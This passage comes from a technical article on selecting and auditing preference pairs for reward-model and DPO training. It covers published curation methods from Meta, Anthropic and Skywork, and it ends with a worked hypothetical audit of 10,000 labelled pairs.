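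The comparison between single-source and two-source pairs is less controlled, because the method of selection changed along with the source. The single-source pairs were the best and worst of five responses, while the two-source pairs had one response from each model.

Across many datasets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from existing candidates, instead of the best and worst responses, raised Llama 3.2's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% when the candidates were its own responses and from 19.4% to 21.7% when they were Mistral's. For Llama 2 with its own responses, the gain was only 0.05 points. There, dropping the reward difference from the formula reduced the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%, while dropping the edit distance raised it to 24.0%, although scores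 on other benchmarks fell. The reward difference is evidently essential, but the best way to measure distance is still unclear.

Irrelevant differences can also come from the labeling rule. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 100 legal questions, each with six sets of retrieved documents. A judge model checked every response separately. If the documents contained the answer, the team preferred responses that attempted an answer, then those faithful to the documents, then correct ones, then complete ones. If the documents didn't contain the answer, the team preferred responses that declined to answer.

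The team discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 possible comparisons. When the documents lacked the answer, two refusals always tied, as did two invented answers, so every remaining pair of this kind was good–bad. A refusal is usually much shorter than an invented answer, so length alone could predict many of those labels. The team found that differences in length were distorting the results. Adding length-balanced pairs and general pairs from outside law improved accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points over the untrained model. The team used language models trained with DPO to act as reward models, so an ordinary reward model might respond less strongly.

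### What Anthropic and Meta kept

In 2022, a team at Anthropic removed the comparisons in which annotators' preferences were weakest and gave all the others equal weight. Such a filter removes pairs that annotators see as close, at every quality level, including ties from which the reward model could have learned that two answers are equally good.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta showed annotators two responses from different models, trained on different mixes of data to make the responses more varied. It used only the pairs in which annotators rated one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other, both for its reward model and for DPO. As the models improved, Meta also made the prompts harder, which lowers the quality of the responses again and should widen the gaps between them.

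Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. Old pairs with poor responses teach a strong policy little, but they help a reward model recognise poor responses when the policy does produce them.

Meta also collected good–good comparisons with dependable labels by letting annotators improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The reward model then learned from a three-way ranking, with the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. The edited response differs from the original mainly where the annotator saw a fault, so most of the difference between them should be relevant. Editing can also produce better answers than any the policy writes. If the original was unacceptable, a successful edit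 adds a good answer to what was a bad–bad comparison.

So Meta discarded the close pairs that came from sampling and used people's edits to create comparisons near the top of the quality range. One risk is that these edits share a recognisable style and the reward model learns to spot edited text, just as it can learn to tell two language models' outputs apart.

### Curation and dataset size at Skywork

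*Skywork-Reward* describes how the developer Skywork AI selected about 80,000 preference pairs from a pool of about 378,000 public ones. About 93% of the pool came from Magpie, a collection in which language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Each Magpie pair contained the best and worst of five responses, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. Skywork ranked these pairs by the average score of their two responses and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10% in everything else.

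This filter selects pairs by the average quality of their two responses. A pair with one excellent and one terrible response has a middling average, so the filter favours pairs in which both responses are good. The difference in quality between the two responses varied widely across the selected pairs.

For safety, Skywork used pairs of refusals and compliant answers. The refusal was the chosen response when the prompt was harmful and the rejected one when it was harmless, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get the harmless prompts wrong. The team left out the straightforward pairs because an early version of the reward model already ranked them correctly. Adding all the adversarial pairs, whose prompts disguise what the user wants, reduced general accuracy more than it improved safety. The team therefore kept only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had ranked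 correctly. This improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy, but it also removed any hard pairs that the model most needed to learn.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 8B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team's mixture | 700,000 | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Skywork's full pool | 378,000 | 91.8% | 92.6% |
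| Skywork's selection | 80,000 | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Selection without overlapping prompts | 77,000 | 93.1% | 94.3% |

Most of the advantage over the 700,000 pairs came from the choice of sources, since it was there before any selection. Removing four-fifths of the pool added only 0.7 and 1.2 points. The comparison doesn't include a random sample of 80,000 pairs from the same pool, which might have done nearly as well as the selected pairs. About 5,000 of the selected prompts seemed to overlap with RewardBench's, but scores rose when Skywork removed them, so the overlap didn't inflate the results.

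Later filtering with several language models cut the selection to 66,000 pairs and raised the scores to 94.9% and 96.3%. Adding back 20,000 carefully chosen Magpie pairs that the first selection had discarded raised the scores again, to 95.5% and 96.8%. The first selection had evidently discarded useful pairs, though the team couldn't tell whether the highest scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

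Its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of curation from that of size more convincingly. The team collected 40 million pairs and curated them in two stages. In the first, people checked labels with the help of search engines and language models. The team trained a reward model on the results, tested it against the human labels, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models labelled the new pairs, given similar examples that people had checked. In the second stage, the team applied the resulting models to the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

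An experiment on an early version of the data followed the average benchmark score over the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Only pairs whose labels passed the checks | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Those pairs plus the failed ones with labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Only pairs that passed checks without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
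| Those pairs plus the failed ones with labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |

The filtered dataset was smaller than the original and did much better, so size can't explain its advantage. The third row adds the failed pairs back with their labels flipped, so its texts are largely the same as in the first row, yet it scores almost 11 points higher. Many of the pairs that a simple filter would have dropped were useful comparisons with the wrong response marked as the winner. Elsewhere in the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data brought almost no gain, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

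Flipping labels worked only because the checks were accurate. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 92% of the flips made using both of the project's reward models, but with only 57% of those made using the first Skywork 8B model, hardly better than flipping at random. Human checking also helped more when it was thorough. Annotators who followed the full procedure, with search and other tools, improved the reward model by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for those who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

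Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when annotators couldn't decide which response was better. In some of these pairs, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in different words. A developer could instead record such pairs as ties. Discarding them may be one reason the project's best reward model came first overall on RewardBench 2 but not on its Ties subset, though no experiment tests this.

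The team also trained a separate reward model on each of the popular public datasets. A model trained on all of them combined had an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. The lowest score, 44.8, came from Anthropic's harmlessness and red-team comparisons. A dataset that narrow would probably do badly on general benchmarks anyway, but the low score is also consistent with the gap in its coverage of good responses.

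### Rules that look at both responses

Newer filters often set separate conditions for the chosen and the rejected response. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) scores answers about images against a checklist of essential and extra criteria written for each question. The chosen response must receive full credit on most of the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit. The rejected response must fail at least one essential criterion or receive only partial credit on two. The total scores must also differ by a minimum amount. For each question, the method keeps the four qualifying pairs with the largest score gaps and uses no response more than twice.

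These conditions exclude nearly all same-level pairs. A vision-language model trained with DPO on the resulting pairs improved from 81.1 to 82.7 on average over three benchmarks. Filtering by outcome alone lowered the score to 75.8. The experiment shows that the method for deciding which responses are sound matters, because a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It doesn't show that good–good pairs would have been harmful, since neither version was designed to include them.

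*DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, forms all ten pairs from five responses and keeps a pair with an imperfect chosen response only if the rejected one is much worse. The paper's rationale is that a wide gap still shows which errors to avoid, while DPO on a close pair would push two similar bad responses in opposite directions. That concern applies only to training a policy.

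*CE-RM* (2026) does the opposite and keeps the hard pairs, to train a reward model that writes out its evaluation before giving a score. From Skywork's 80,000 pairs, it keeps about 29,000 that a small language model ranked correctly no more than 60% of the time. On raw data, this rule would keep mislabeled pairs along with hard ones. It is safer on an already cleaned dataset, where the reward model can learn the most from the hard pairs.

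Poor prompts also cause bad pairs. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled several responses to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions. When instructions were clear and complete, both the best and the worst responses were better. The rejected response in a best–worst pair is then less likely to be a trivial failure, and a larger share of pairs will be good–good.

The team used GPT-4o to rewrite instructions that led to low-scoring responses, then sampled new responses. DPO on the repaired dataset gave Llama-3-8B a length-adjusted win rate of 18.8%, compared with 11.9% on the original. Filtering the original dataset instead lowered the win rate to 9.0%, though part of that difference may be because filtering left fewer examples. Rewriting sometimes changed the task (88.4% of rewritten instructions kept it in a human check), and rewriting too many instructions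 made results worse with SimPO.

Meta saw a similar effect when it filtered the code examples that Llama 3 was trained to imitate. A strict quality filter made the model worse because it mostly removed examples with difficult prompts, and Meta recovered the loss by revising the hardest examples until they passed. A quality filter on preference pairs can do the same damage, since most bad–bad pairs come from hard prompts.

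### An audit of 10,000 pairs

Suppose a developer audits 10,000 labelled pairs to decide what to do with them. Three annotators rate each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other response in its pair, and 5 is the pass mark. A pair is close if its two average ratings differ by less than 1 point, medium if they differ by 1 to 3 points, and wide if they differ by more than 3.

| | Close | Medium | Wide | Total |
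|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–good | 3,400 | 2,300 | 200 | 5,900 |
| Good–bad | 150 | 1,050 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Bad–bad | 700 | 280 | 20 | 1,000 |

Ratings are too noisy for deciding whether to keep an individual pair. If one annotator's rating has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two averages of three ratings each has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so many pairs in the first column actually have a medium gap. The developer therefore takes up to 200 pairs from each cell and has five new annotators compare the two responses in each pair without seeing the old label.

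| Cell | New majority agrees with old label | Decision | Pairs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–good, close | 54% | Relabel 1,200 with a tie option, drop 2,200 | 1,200 |
| Good–good, medium | 76% | Keep, collect 300 on harmful requests | 2,600 |
| Good–good, wide | 93% | Keep | 200 |
| Good–bad, close | 56% | Relabel all, collect 450 | 600 |
| Good–bad, medium | 81% | Keep | 1,050 |
| Good–bad, wide | 96% | Relabel contradicted pairs, drop 900 | 1,000 |
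| Bad–bad, close | 51% | Relabel 200 with a tie option, drop 500 | 200 |
| Bad–bad, medium | 72% | Keep, collect 720 | 1,000 |
| Bad–bad, wide | too few to say | Keep | 20 |

The largest cell has the least reliable labels. In 64% of the close good–good pairs, the chosen response is the longer one, which suggests that annotators used length to break ties. Of the 1,200 pairs that go back to annotators, 700 return as ties and enter training with a target of one half. For each of the other 500, most annotators agree on a winner. Relabelling the remaining 2,200 would be expensive and add little beyond what the first 1,200 provide.

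In the medium good–good cell, about a quarter of the old labels disagree with the new majority. The developer leaves them unchanged because honest differences of opinion would produce about that much disagreement. Among the wide good–bad pairs, 76 of the 1,900 labels favour a response that the raters scored more than 3 points lower. Most of these are probably mistakes rather than differences of opinion, so the developer sends all 76 back to annotators before training. The developer also drops 900 pairs whose rejected response is blank, cut off or in the wrong language, but keeps several hundred others of that kind, enough for the reward model to learn that such responses are bad.

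Close good–bad pairs are scarce, but they provide the most information about the distance between good and bad responses. To find more, the developer samples many responses to prompts that the policy answers acceptably about half the time, has people rate the responses, and pairs those just above the pass mark with those just below it. For medium bad–bad pairs, the developer uses hard prompts on which every sample fails and looks for answers that are wrong to different degrees.

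A developer who drops a close comparison between two bad responses can still use their ratings. Both responses are labelled unacceptable, and adding a loss term on those labels can keep their scores below zero.

Every cell in the table contains some pairs, but an average over all prompts can hide a gap in one kind of prompt. Of the 600 pairs on harmful requests, 410 compare two harmful answers and 190 compare a harmful answer with a flat refusal. None compares two safe answers, so the data has no examples of a thoughtful refusal being preferred to a blunt one. Anthropic had the same problem in 2022. Sampling more responses wouldn't help much, because the policy rarely writes thoughtful refusals. The developer instead asks annotators to improve 300 blunt refusals and pairs each edited version with its original.

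The final dataset has 7,870 pairs, 1,470 of them new. To see whether the changes helped, the developer trains one reward model on the old dataset and one on the new, and tests both on 800 separate pairs from each group of cells. The overall figure weights each group by its share of the original 10,000 pairs.

| Test pairs | Share of original data | Old dataset | Audited dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
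| Good–good, close | 34% | 58% | 55% |
| Good–good, medium | 23% | 72% | 75% |
| Good–bad, close or medium | 12% | 74% | 82% |
| Good–bad, wide | 19% | 97% | 96% |
| Bad–bad, close | 7% | 54% | 53% |
| Bad–bad, medium | 2.8% | 61% | 72% |
| Same level, wide | 2.2% | 90% | 90% |
| Overall | 100% | 71.1% | 71.7% |

The new reward model is 8 points better at separating acceptable from unacceptable answers when they are fairly close, and 11 points better on medium bad–bad pairs. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.7 points before rounding, so a developer who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the audit had failed. A random test set of 1,000 pairs would contain only 28 medium bad–bad pairs, so the standard error of accuracy on them would be about 9 points.

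The 3-point drop on close good–good pairs could be chance. It could also be a good sign, because a reward model that no longer rewards length will agree less often with the new annotators if they also favour longer answers. Testing on pairs of equal length would help to settle this. Accuracy has no meaning for the recorded ties, so the developer checks how far apart the two scores are. Franzone and colleagues record which criterion decided each pair, so accuracy can be reported separately for wrong refusals, unfaithful answers and incomplete answers.
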